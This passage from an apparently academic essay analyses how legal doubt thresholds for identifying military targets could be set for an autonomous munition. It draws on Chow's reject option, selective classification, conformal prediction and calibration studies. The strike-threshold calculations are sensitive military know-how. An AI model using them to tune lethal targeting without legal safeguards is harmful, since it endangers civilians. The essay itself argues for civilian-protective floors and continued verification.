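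Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque imports ideas from outside the law. This is a reasonable objection to the distinction between killing and letting die, which is controversial among philosophers and not mentioned in the Protocol. It has less force against the minimum requirement of a reasonable belief, which is close to the Galić judgment and to the "honest and genuine belief" in the US manual. Someone who sees no moral difference between killing and letting die could still accept that requirement.

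Haque's article deals only with attacks on people, but it can fairly be extended to the vehicles on the rural road, since most have someone inside.

### Schmitt and Schauss's inequality

Schmitt and Schauss want the permitted doubt to reflect the balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations that runs through the law of armed conflict. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty they would accept. They argue that an attack becomes lawful, so far as identification is concerned, when

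V(DE) · P(DE) > V(UH) · P(UH)

The left side is the expected military benefit:

- V(DE) is the value of the desired effect. It depends on what the attack would achieve at the time, and not on the type of target. Cutting an enemy communications link is worth less if the enemy has a backup, and hitting troops who are retreating in disarray is usually worth less than hitting troops who are shooting at you.
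- P(DE) is the probability of achieving that effect.

The right side is the expected harm from a mistaken identification:

- V(UH) is the value placed on the unintended harm to civilians or civilian objects if the target turns out to be protected.
- P(UH) is the probability of that harm.

Each probability has components:

P(DE) = P(TI) · P(KD) · N(KD)

P(UH) = P(TM) · P(KD)

P(TI) is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and P(TM) is the probability that the attacker has mistaken a protected person or object for a military objective. P(KD) is the probability that the strike will kill or damage its intended target. N(KD) is the strength of the connection between that death or damage and the effect the attacker wants.

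Schmitt and Schauss illustrate these terms with an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. Live video of the commander walking in gives a higher P(TI) than an informant's tip from several days ago. P(KD) depends on the weapon, whether the building is wood or concrete, and where the commander is inside it. N(KD) is high if the group would fall apart without its leader and low if a competent successor would soon take over. But if the attacker only wants to disrupt the group for a few hours during another operation, N(KD) may be high even when a successor is ready.

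P(KD) is normally the same on both sides when the target is a person, since a bullet is equally dangerous to a soldier and a civilian. It can differ for objects. A bomb chosen for a hardened bunker is more likely to destroy the building if it turns out to be an ordinary house.

The inequality covers only the possibility that the target itself is protected. Attackers must still assess incidental harm, including harm to bystanders, under the separate proportionality rule.

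The two authors repeatedly warn against using their formulas mechanically. They think the value of an attack's effect cannot be expressed in numbers, nor the chance of achieving it calculated precisely, and they do not say how much certainty is enough. They offer the inequality as a way to think about the factors involved. They believe competent commanders usually have a sense of how important a target is and how likely an operation is to succeed.

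### The inequality on the rural road

An autonomous munition does not have that sense, so someone has to give it a numerical threshold. Putting figures into the inequality goes against its authors' advice, but it shows what threshold their theory would imply.

Suppose that identification is the only uncertainty. The munition always destroys what it hits, so P(KD) is 1, and destroying a launcher always achieves the desired effect, so N(KD) is 1 as well. P(TI) is then simply *p*, and P(TM) is 1 − *p*. The inequality becomes

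V(DE) · *p* > V(UH) · (1 − *p*)

and rearranging it gives

*p* > V(UH) / (V(DE) + V(UH))

The right-hand side is the threshold. Only the ratio of the two values matters, so the units are arbitrary. In 1970, C. K. Chow derived a rule with a similar structure for classifiers that are allowed to decline to answer.

Suppose the harm of destroying a lorry or tractor, including the probable death of its driver, is 20. The table uses four possible values for destroying a launcher in the invented campaign of 200 vehicles, 64 of which are launchers.

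| Value of destroying a launcher | Threshold | Launchers destroyed | Lorries and tractors destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 19 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 47 | 13 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 59 | 41 |

In the top row, the exact threshold is slightly above 0.952, so the munition does not strike even the vehicles with a *p* of 0.95. In the next row, striking the vehicles with a *p* of exactly 0.80 would destroy 16 launchers, with a benefit of 5 each, and four civilian vehicles, with a harm of 20 each. The total benefit and total harm are both 80, so the munition does not strike, because the inequality requires the benefit to be greater than the harm.

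Relaxing the assumptions can change the threshold. If destroying a launcher worth 5 has only half the intended effect, perhaps because the enemy has spares, N(KD) falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises from 0.80 to about 0.89. If launchers are sturdier than lorries, so that a strike destroys 60% of launchers but 90% of lorries, the threshold rises from 0.80 to about 0.86. If the weapon is equally unreliable against both, P(KD) cancels out and the threshold stays at 0.80.

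These results seem sensible for launchers of low or moderate value, since a launcher that hardly matters is not worth much risk to a farmer. They are harder to accept when the launcher is very valuable. With a launcher worth 40, the munition may strike a vehicle with a *p* of 0.40, even though it is probably a lorry or tractor. With a launcher worth 50, it strikes every vehicle in the group with a *p* of 0.30, destroying 28 civilian vehicles and 12 launchers.

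### Whether the scale needs a floor

Schmitt and Schauss defend their sliding scale by comparing it to the proportionality rule, which permits a great deal of incidental harm when the military advantage is great enough. The comparison is imperfect because, as Sari points out, the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed against military objectives, so attackers have to verify the target before they weigh the incidental harm. A farmer who dies because a bomb hit the launcher next to his lorry is an incidental casualty, but the Protocol treats an attack on the lorry itself, with him in it, as a different kind of wrong.

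The value of finding a launcher may also justify searching harder, but it does not make a particular vehicle more likely to be one. When *p* is 0.40, the vehicle is more likely to be civilian than a launcher, and there is doubt in any ordinary sense of the word. It is hard to see what purpose the presumption of civilian status would serve if it did not apply in that case.

The US manual's good-faith test supports the same conclusion. A commander who thinks a vehicle is probably a lorry cannot have an honest and genuine belief that it is a launcher, however great the military advantage of destroying a launcher would be. So the expected advantage can affect how confident the commander needs to be, but the commander must still believe the vehicle is a launcher.

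Schmitt and Schauss would probably respond by repeating that nobody should apply the inequality mechanically. A human commander who found that it favoured bombing probable farmers would presumably reconsider the values or order another look. This is a fair defence of the inequality as an aid to human judgment, but it does not cover a munition that compares *p* with a stored threshold and strikes, because no one reconsiders anything between the comparison and the strike.

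They could also point to a minimum standard they already accept. They agree with the Bothe, Partsch and Solf commentary that attackers may not act on speculation, and they note that nobody seems to oppose this. But this standard concerns the quality of the evidence, and an estimate of 0.40 need not be speculative. It might come from clear images and thousands of tests in which 40% of similar-looking vehicles were launchers, which would be good evidence that the vehicle was probably civilian.

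Schmitt could give a better reply. In 2016, Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman urged the Department of Defense to recognize a presumption of civilian status in several situations, including "where the preponderance of evidence points to civilian status" and where the officer is not fairly confident that the person is a lawful target. In the 2023 post that defended the sliding scale, Schmitt recalled this proposal and wrote that attackers have an affirmative obligation to conclude that the target is a military objective. Together, these statements suggest that Schmitt would let the permitted doubt vary only as long as *p* is at least 0.50. Schauss did not co-write the 2016 proposal, but the joint article does not rule out such a minimum.

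In the simplified example, a floor of 0.50 has the same effect as capping V(DE) at V(UH). The attacker may not treat a launcher as more important than a lorry and its driver when deciding whether a vehicle is likely enough to be a launcher, but may do so for every other purpose. The floor doesn't affect launchers worth 1 and 5, whose thresholds are already above 0.50, but it raises the threshold to 0.50 for launchers worth 40 or 50.

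The main argument against any minimum is that it can mean accepting a risk of very great harm in extreme cases. Suppose a vehicle has a *p* of 0.40 and, if it is a launcher, is about to fire a chemical warhead at a crowded town. Haque's minimum would forbid the strike, which means accepting a 40% chance of a massacre to avoid a 60% chance of killing a farmer. Many people would find that hard to accept, and a human commander might well order the strike anyway. Nasu and Watts quote Bill Boothby, a retired British air commodore and legal scholar, who thinks an object's dubious character may be enough to justify attacking it when the danger is a surprise attack.

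Still, this case is a poor basis for a munition's settings. Whoever sets the threshold before launch is setting it for every vehicle the munition meets, and will rarely know that one of them is about to attack a town. If the commander enters a high value because launchers are dangerous in general, the munition will strike probable civilians all along the road. A commander with specific intelligence about an imminent attack can use it to raise *p* for the right vehicle, for example by limiting the search to the place where the launcher is expected. If there should be an exception for emergencies, it is safer to leave it to someone who can see the emergency.

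A sliding scale with a floor therefore fits the law better than a fixed threshold or a sliding scale without one. The stakes can determine how far above the floor the threshold should be, as the US and Norwegian manuals seem to allow. How high the floor should be is less clear. The lowest defensible figure is 0.50, but Haque requires the evidence of military status to clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and Schmitt's phrase "fairly confident" also suggests a higher figure. If a launcher is worth 40, moving the floor from 0.50 to 0.70 would spare the 20 vehicles with a *p* of 0.60, made up of 12 launchers and eight other vehicles.

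## How machine learning decides when not to answer

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they were designing machines to read printed characters. A smudged 3 can look like an 8, and a machine that always has to answer will sometimes guess wrong. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should decline to read a character. Engineers call this the reject option, because the machine rejects the input instead of labelling it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how the number of errors depends on how often the machine declines.

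### Chow's rule

A classifier of this kind estimates how probable each possible label is. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and declining to answer always costs *d*. The expected loss of giving a label is then the probability that it is wrong, so the best label to give is the most probable one. If that label has a probability of *q*, its expected loss is 1 − *q*. Under Chow's rule, the classifier declines when this is more than the price of declining:

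1 − *q* > *d*, or equivalently *q* < 1 − *d*

If *d* is 0.1, the machine reads a character as an 8 when it is at least 90% likely to be one. It leaves less certain characters to a clerk.

With two labels, the penalty for declining must be below 0.5, or the classifier would have no reason to decline. The more probable label is right at least half the time, so choosing it has an expected loss of at most 0.5. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give this limit in their survey of the field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, and add that researchers usually assume a constant penalty, although it may vary in practice.

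The rule also works when some mistakes are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which the classifier calculates the expected loss of each possible answer and declines if the smallest is greater than the loss assigned to declining.

Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rates alone, without knowing the right answers. In the invented campaign on the rural road, 20 vehicles have a *p* of 0.80, so refusing to strike them spares about four civilian vehicles, even if no one finds out which four. Both this calculation and Chow's rule require *p* to be accurate.

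### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases in which a classifier gives an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs of vehicles as launchers or lorries. The table ranks the photographs by confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely label. In each row, the last two columns give the results if the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least as high as in that row.

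| Confidence | Label correct? | Coverage with the threshold here | Selective risk with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.94 | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.86 | No | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.74 | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| 0.68 | No | 80% | 25% |
| 0.61 | Yes | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | No | 100% | 30% |

If the classifier labels everything, it gets three photographs wrong. With a threshold of 0.90 it makes no mistakes, but leaves six photographs unlabelled, three of which it would have labelled correctly. Raising the threshold can also increase the selective risk. Moving it from 0.74 to 0.86 increases the risk from 14% to 20%, because the two answers it removes were both correct. Over thousands of photographs these increases mostly disappear, as long as the classifier tends to be more confident when it is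 right.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage and is useful for comparing confidence scores. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested two scores on the same network, which sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. One score was the network's highest output. The other measured how much the output varied when the researchers switched off random parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the network got 10% of its answers wrong with the first score and more than 20% wrong with the second.

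The table counts all mistakes equally, which would be wrong for the munition. Mistaking a lorry for a launcher may kill a farmer, while mistaking a launcher for a lorry lets the launcher escape. In machine learning both labels count as answers, even though the munition holds its fire when it chooses "lorry".

### Engage, abort or look again

Suppose that striking a civilian vehicle costs 20 and losing a launcher costs 5. If the munition engages a vehicle, the expected loss is 20(1 − *p*), because the vehicle is civilian with probability 1 − *p*. If it aborts, the expected loss is 5*p*. Engaging is better when

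20(1 − *p*) < 5*p*

20 < 25*p*

*p* > 0.80

Suppose the munition can also suspend the attack and look again, with a loss of 1. Engaging is better than looking again when 20(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* is above 0.95. Aborting is better than looking again when 5*p* < 1, which means *p* is below 0.20. Between 0.20 and 0.95, the munition should look again.

| *p* | Expected loss of engaging | Expected loss of aborting | Price of looking again | Best choice |
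|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.25 | 1 | Abort |
| 0.30 | 14 | 1.50 | 1 | Look again |
| 0.60 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Look again |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Look again |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.75 | 1 | Engage or look again |

The harm of a mistaken strike is the same as before, but the munition now engages only if *p* is at least 0.95, instead of 0.80. When waiting adds little loss, a strike has to be better than both waiting and giving up. In the invented campaign, the option to look again reduces the total expected loss from 245 to 125.

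If looking again carries a penalty of *c*, the munition should engage above 1 − *c*/20 and abort below *c*/5. When *c* is 0.2, these cut-offs are 0.99 and 0.04. They move closer together as *c* rises and meet at 0.80 when *c* is 4. When *c* is above 4, the munition should never look again, just as a two-label classifier should never decline when *d* is above 0.5.

The penalty for abstaining has to include all the consequences of waiting. *Learning with Rejection* gives the example of a medical classifier whose penalty for abstaining may be the cost of additional tests. For the munition, the penalty includes fuel, delay, the chance that a launcher drives away, and any mistakes the munition still makes after the second look.

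For example, suppose that there is time for only one more pass. Its reading is correct 95% of the time for launchers and civilian vehicles alike, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first look. If a vehicle has a *p* of 0.60, a reading of "launcher" raises this to 0.97 and the munition strikes. A reading of "lorry" lowers it to 0.07 and the munition aborts. The remaining mistakes have an expected loss of 0.55, so if fuel and delay add 0.45, the total expected loss is 1. The total is about 0.74 for a vehicle with a *p* of 0.95 and 1.30 for one with a *p* of 0.20. Another pass is therefore the best choice when *p* is between about 0.25 and 0.96, which is close to the range found by treating the loss from another pass as constant. But a second image from the same angle in the same light would probably repeat any mistake in the first, so it would be worth much less.

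### The duty to keep checking

The verification duty has a similar effect because, in Schmitt and Schauss's account, it continues even after the attacker is certain enough to attack. As long as there is more than a speculative chance that the target is not a military objective, the attacker must use any feasible means of resolving the remaining doubt. On the rural road, a munition that can easily make a second pass should therefore do so, even if a *p* of 0.80 would otherwise be enough to strike.

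They also propose a test for when a precaution is not feasible. It compares the military burden of taking the precaution with the risk to civilians, each weighted by its probability. The precaution is infeasible only if the burden is "excessive", meaning that it significantly outweighs the risk. Relevant burdens include danger to the attacking force and the use of a scarce weapon that might be more valuable later. The US manual also lists time and money.

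This test can require more checking than the loss calculation does. If a vehicle has a *p* of 0.97, the expected harm of striking it is 20 × 0.03, or 0.6. Looking again carries a military loss of 1, so the calculation favours an immediate strike. But a military loss of 1 hardly seems excessive compared with a civilian risk of 0.6, at least if the second look would remove most of that risk, so under the test the munition should look again. At a *p* of 0.995 the risk is only 0.1, and a military loss ten times as great could well be excessive. The exact cut-off is unclear because the test has no figure for "excessive".

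Under both the law and the calculation, attackers may need less certainty when they cannot look again. If the munition is almost out of fuel, the penalty for another pass rises sharply and the threshold for engaging falls back to 0.80. The munition could then strike a vehicle that it would have circled an hour earlier. This is reasonable if the fuel shortage was unavoidable, but a commander who launches the munition with too little fuel for a second look has in effect chosen the lower threshold in advance.

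### What the formula leaves out

Without the option to look again, the munition should engage when *p* is greater than 20/(20 + 5). Schmitt and Schauss's inequality gives the same threshold, V(UH)/(V(DE) + V(UH)), when V(UH) is 20 and V(DE) is 5. The two match because failing to destroy a launcher worth 5 counts as a loss of 5. As before, this assumes that identification is the only uncertainty.

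Because of this match, an engineer could build the sliding scale into a munition with one line of code. The match does not make the result lawful, because the law contains several things the formula lacks.

An engineer can add a floor of 0.50, but the mathematics of expected loss does not justify it, so the justification has to come from the law.

The formula also takes no account of the presumption of civilian status. Suppose intelligence reports show that nine out of ten vehicles using a certain track at night are launchers. Every vehicle on the track then has a *p* of 0.90 before the camera has recorded anything. If the munition can only engage or abort, the formula favours striking all of them unseen. Under the verification duty, attackers have to check the particular object they are about to strike, and the presumption means they start by treating it as civilian until they have information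 about it. Lawyers might disagree about how far a vehicle's location counts as such information, but the formula treats a *p* of 0.90 the same whether it comes from a clear image or from the traffic on the road.

The law also includes a duty to gather information, while Chow's rule takes the input as given. *BARS (2026)* observes that existing abstention methods also start from evidence already collected and decide once whether to use it. Its proposed method is closer to the verification duty, because it draws more samples until it has enough evidence or reaches a fixed limit, and declines to answer if the case is still too difficult. However, these samples are repeated responses to the same question. A munition would need a new view of the vehicle, because processing the same image again would not show what a tarpaulin covers.

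### Limiting errors instead of pricing them

Assigning a numerical cost to a farmer's death is uncomfortable, and costs can be hard to compare even in less serious cases. Franc and colleagues mention applications in which the cost of a mistake and the cost of declining to answer are measured in different physical units. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine choosing suitable costs for switching off an autopilot.

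An alternative is to set a maximum selective risk and answer as many cases as possible within it. A user can also set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer (2026)* takes this approach to scientific questions. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate (2019)* points out that a limit on abstention makes sense when the bottleneck is handling the rejected cases, for example because few people are available to review them.

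Franc and colleagues proved that all these approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected loss is below some cut-off and decline when it is above. A limit on errors therefore still implies a penalty for declining, but the user does not see it.

Suppose the commander lets the munition strike as many vehicles as it can, provided that no more than one in eight strikes hits a civilian vehicle. In the campaign of 200 vehicles, it can then strike every vehicle with a *p* of 0.80 or 0.95, which destroys 35 launchers and five civilian vehicles. The average error rate is 12.5%, but among the vehicles with a *p* of 0.80 it is 20%. For those strikes, the commander has accepted the loss of one civilian vehicle for every four launchers, just as if the costs had been set at 20 and 5.

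Under a looser limit that allows a quarter of strikes to hit civilian vehicles, the munition can strike every vehicle with a *p* of 0.60 or more and still be below it. The best strategy under this limit is to strike more vehicles until the error rate reaches it. In the proof, the strategy answers borderline cases at random with a fixed probability. Here, the munition would strike about one in nine of the vehicles with a *p* of 0.30, chosen at random, although each is more likely to be civilian than a launcher. The successful strikes on other vehicles would keep the overall error rate within the limit.

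The verification duty and the doubt rule apply to each vehicle separately, so accuracy on other vehicles cannot justify striking one that is probably a lorry. A limit on the overall error rate may be a useful extra safeguard, but it cannot replace a threshold for each vehicle.

### Guarantees from testing

In practice the munition has only an estimate of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Another solution is to choose the threshold by testing the classifier on examples whose labels are known.

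In one such method, developed by Geifman and El-Yaniv, the user chooses a maximum selective risk and an acceptable chance that the guarantee will fail. The algorithm ranks the test examples by confidence and tries a series of thresholds. At each one, it counts the errors among the examples above the threshold and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It looks for the threshold with the greatest coverage that keeps this upper estimate within the user's maximum.

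The calculation has to allow for luck. Suppose a classifier labels 100 test photographs correctly. A classifier with a true error rate of 6.7% would do this about once in a thousand tests, so the tester can say with 99.9% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6.7%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take 688 correct answers in a row. Trying several thresholds gives more chances of a lucky result, so the algorithm applies a stricter standard to each.

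The thresholds were chosen using about 25,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on a similar number. The table gives the coverage achieved when selective risk was guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to be at most 2%. When the model made five guesses, its answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

| Network | Coverage with five guesses | Coverage with one guess |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54% | 23% |
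| ResNet-50 | 59% | 26% |

In all four tests, the actual error rate was below 2%. Newer networks make fewer mistakes, so the coverage figures are mainly of historical interest. A munition would also have fewer categories to distinguish, but it would get only one guess.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, because the score only has to rank the cases. A bad ranking reduces coverage or makes the limit impossible to meet. But the guarantee covers all errors together, and Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of false positives and false negatives for later work. For the munition, a tester could control false positives separately by counting only the "launcher" labels as answers. The selective risk would then be the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles.

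*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same basic approach to language models, so that a model answers a question only when its uncertainty is below a tested threshold.

Developers can also train a model to decide when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain (2026)* found that the apparent advantage of this training came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. It cites a similar 2023 finding about image and other classifiers. Anyone comparing two munitions should therefore check whether the one with fewer errors is better at recognizing doubtful cases or only better at identifying vehicles. Another advantage of an external threshold is that a commander can change it without retraining the model.

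Learned abstention may also come without any guarantee. *Selective Prediction Intervals (2026)* describes such a system and warns that its decision to abstain is a sign of difficulty and "not a certification of safety". A decision to answer does not certify safety either.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It can be added to almost any existing classifier. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing (2026)* explains that the method measures the uncertainty of a model that already works well, rather than trying to solve the prediction problem again.

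In the most common version, the user sets aside some labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training. Suppose there are 99 vehicles in this calibration set:

1. For each vehicle, calculate how badly the correct label fits the image. A simple score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label.
2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest. This is the cut-off.
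3. For a new vehicle, calculate the same score for "launcher" and for "lorry". Keep each label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new vehicle is like the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data (2026)* includes a version of this proof.

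With two possible labels, the set can contain one label, both or neither. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a set with one label as an answer and the other two cases as reasons to decline. If both labels remain, the image is ambiguous, as when it shows a long vehicle under a tarpaulin. If neither remains, the vehicle, perhaps a combine harvester, may be unlike anything in the training data.

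This distinction is useful because a *p* near 0.50 indicates only ambiguity. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that most classifiers trained to separate two classes contain no information about whether a new input resembles their training data. A harvester might therefore get a *p* of 0.97. Conformal prediction does not always solve this, since it produces an empty set only if both labels score as poor fits. With the simple score above, "launcher" would count as a good fit at a *p* of 0.97. Detecting the harvester would require a score that also measures how much the image resembles the training images.

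The 90% guarantee is also easy to misread. It applies to all the sets together, including those with both labels, which are always correct but of no use to the munition. Suppose the guarantee is 95%, exactly 5% of the sets are wrong, and no set is empty. If half of the 200 vehicles get a single label, all ten errors must be among those 100 vehicles, so the selective risk is 10%. In general, it is

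(overall error rate − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one label

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this rate. They showed that a system relying on one fixed calibration set must also allow for the chance that the set was unrepresentative.

Even the corrected rate is an average over launchers and civilian vehicles, so a system could meet it while making most of its mistakes about tractors. The survey-data paper similarly finds that an overall guarantee does not ensure reliable predictions for each subgroup of people.

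If a classifier makes more errors than the user will accept, it must abstain in some cases, whatever statistical method is used. Suppose it gets 10% of cases wrong and the user will accept only 2%. Even if it could identify its own mistakes perfectly, it would have to decline about 8% of cases. *BARS* describes a more general result for methods that guarantee coverage without making assumptions about how the data are distributed. When the underlying error rate is too high, any such method must abstain in a fixed share of cases. This limits how far a military can reduce the number of false aborts without improving the sensor or the classifier.

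### The assumption behind the guarantees

Both types of guarantee require the test vehicles to be like those the munition will meet. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume the examples are independent random draws from the same population. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, meaning that the examples would be equally likely to arrive in any order. If the calibration images come from a summer exercise and the mission is in winter, neither assumption holds.

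Researchers have tried to relax these assumptions. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model (2026)* discusses a version of conformal prediction that works without exchangeability, but its guarantee weakens as the data depart further from exchangeability, and a commander would rarely know how far they had departed. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback (2025)* allows for an adversary, which is more realistic in war, where the enemy may disguise launchers as lorries. Its method learns from partial feedback after each decision, which a munition that destroys itself in its first strike cannot do. A fleet could share what it learns, but only if someone finds out what each munition hit, and people will seldom go back to inspect the vehicles that were spared.

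## Whether a confidence score measures the doubt the law means

So far, *p* has been the true probability that a vehicle on the rural road is a launcher. A real munition has only a score, a number between 0 and 1 that its software calculates from an image. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that armed forces can use such scores to apply the doubt rule, because doubt is closely linked to uncertainty and so can be expressed as a level of confidence. They would choose a figure, such as 80%, and treat any target that scores below it as doubtful. The figure would have to be at least 50%, because below that the uncertainty would exceed the certainty.

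Vestner expects this because software needs numerical settings, and the "reasonable commander" standard supplies none. The proposal works only if a score of 0.80 means the target is 80% likely to be lawful. There are several reasons it might not.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so about 80% of the vehicles with a score of 0.80 should be launchers. The most common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. An error of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

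Image classifiers can do quite well in familiar conditions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six types of network on ImageNet. The newer ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the photographs correctly and had a calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038. The newer networks tended to be underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied.

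Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, reducing it to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. This method divides the network's raw outputs by one number, chosen using labelled examples, before converting them into probabilities.

Results for overhead images are similar. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images. On clear images, the average calibration error was 0.034 for networks trained on overhead images and 0.038 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

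These averages can hide large errors at the scores that lead to a strike. Suppose a munition scores 1,000 vehicles, and its scores are perfectly calibrated for 900 of them. The other 100 all have a score of 0.95, but only 65 are launchers. The calibration error is only 0.03, yet 35 of the 100 vehicles the munition is most likely to strike are civilian. A tester should therefore check calibration near the threshold and, where there are enough examples, separately for each type of vehicle.

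A score can also be well calibrated without being useful. In the invented campaign, 64 of the 200 vehicles were launchers, so a munition that gave every vehicle a score of 0.32 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell launchers from other vehicles. Lehmann and colleagues found a milder example, in which a simple network with random, untrained filters was about as well calibrated as the others on clear images but roughly ten percentage points less accurate.

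Recalibration does not solve this problem. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but did not make a classifier better at choosing which cases to decline. With two labels, this is because temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so a tractor that ranked above a launcher will still rank above it. Recalibration can still help a commander set the right threshold.

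### How common launchers are

Even with an accurate detector, the probability that a match is really a launcher depends on how common launchers are among the vehicles on that road. Suppose the software reports a match for 95% of launchers and, wrongly, for 2% of civilian vehicles. The table shows the expected results for 2,000 vehicles.

| Launchers per 100 vehicles | Launchers matched | Civilian vehicles matched | *p* after a match |
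|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 40 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 95 | 38 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 380 | 32 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 950 | 20 | 0.98 |

The detector is the same in every row. With a threshold of 0.95, the munition should strike after a match if half the vehicles on the road are launchers, but not if only one in 20 is. The cut-off is about 29 launchers per 100 vehicles.

A classifier's score includes an assumption about how common launchers are, usually their share of the training images. Developers often include many examples of rare objects so that the software can learn them. If half the training images showed launchers, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher on a road where launchers and civilian vehicles are equally common. On a road where only 5 in 100 vehicles are launchers, the starting odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so the correct *p* is 0.50.

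Correcting the score is easy if the commander knows what share of the vehicles are launchers and the vehicles look the same as those in the training images. But commanders will seldom know that share well, and it can change within an hour if a military convoy passes through. If intelligence officers estimate that 20 to 40 of every 100 vehicles are launchers, *p* after a match is between 0.92 and 0.97. A threshold of 0.95 falls inside that range, so the decision to strike would depend on the officers' guess.

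The correction also creates a legal difficulty. Unless the munition accounts for how common launchers are, *p* will be wrong. But on the track where nine out of ten vehicles are launchers, accounting for this may push *p* over the threshold even when the image is poor.

One solution is to set two conditions for a strike. The corrected *p* must reach the threshold, and the image must provide strong evidence, for example by being at least 20 times as likely to come from a launcher as from a civilian vehicle. A match from the detector above would meet the second condition, because a match is 47.5 times as likely for a launcher as for a civilian vehicle (95% divided by 2%), but an unseen vehicle on the track would not meet it. The system could then hold back because launchers are rare, but it could not strike because they are common unless it also had good evidence about the particular vehicle.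 This fits the verification duty and the presumption of civilian status better than a single threshold does.

### Cloud, blur and noise

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Lehmann and colleagues trained and calibrated the classifiers only on clear images, as a developer who could not predict the weather might. They then added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to the test images, at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 networks.

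| Added to the images | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

On clear images, the average was 84%. Confidence did not fall as fast as accuracy, and almost every network became overconfident. If confidence had kept pace, the classifiers could have declined the cases they were likely to get wrong. At level 3 of cloud, all but one network had a calibration error above 0.2, and at level 5 the errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

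The researchers then let the classifiers decline the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. On clear images, this improved accuracy on the rest, but the gain shrank towards zero as conditions got worse. For a few networks it became slightly negative, meaning their predictions were more likely to be right on the images they declined than on those they answered. Temperature scaling did not help. At cloud level 3, the average error of the networks trained on overhead imagery was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it.

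The results also cast doubt on the common practice of choosing software by comparing products in good conditions. The ranking of the 16 networks by calibration on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud. A military that bought the best-calibrated munition after a clear-weather trial would therefore know little about which one to use under cloud.

The experiment differs from the rural road example in some ways. The classifiers chose among 10 to 45 categories, so they had more ways to be wrong than a munition with two labels. The cloud was artificial, and at level 5 it covered the whole image. The researchers trained only the final layer of each classifier, and retraining the whole network might have given better results. The exact figures would therefore not carry over to a munition, but the overconfidence appeared with all three kinds of damage.

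Hekler and colleagues found a more encouraging result with ordinary photographs. As they damaged the images, the newer networks became better calibrated, because the damage pushed them toward overconfidence and this offset their initial underconfidence. But recalibrating a network on clear images removes that initial underconfidence. At the two highest levels of damage, the EVA network was better calibrated without this correction. A developer who tunes the scores for good weather may therefore make them less accurate in bad weather.

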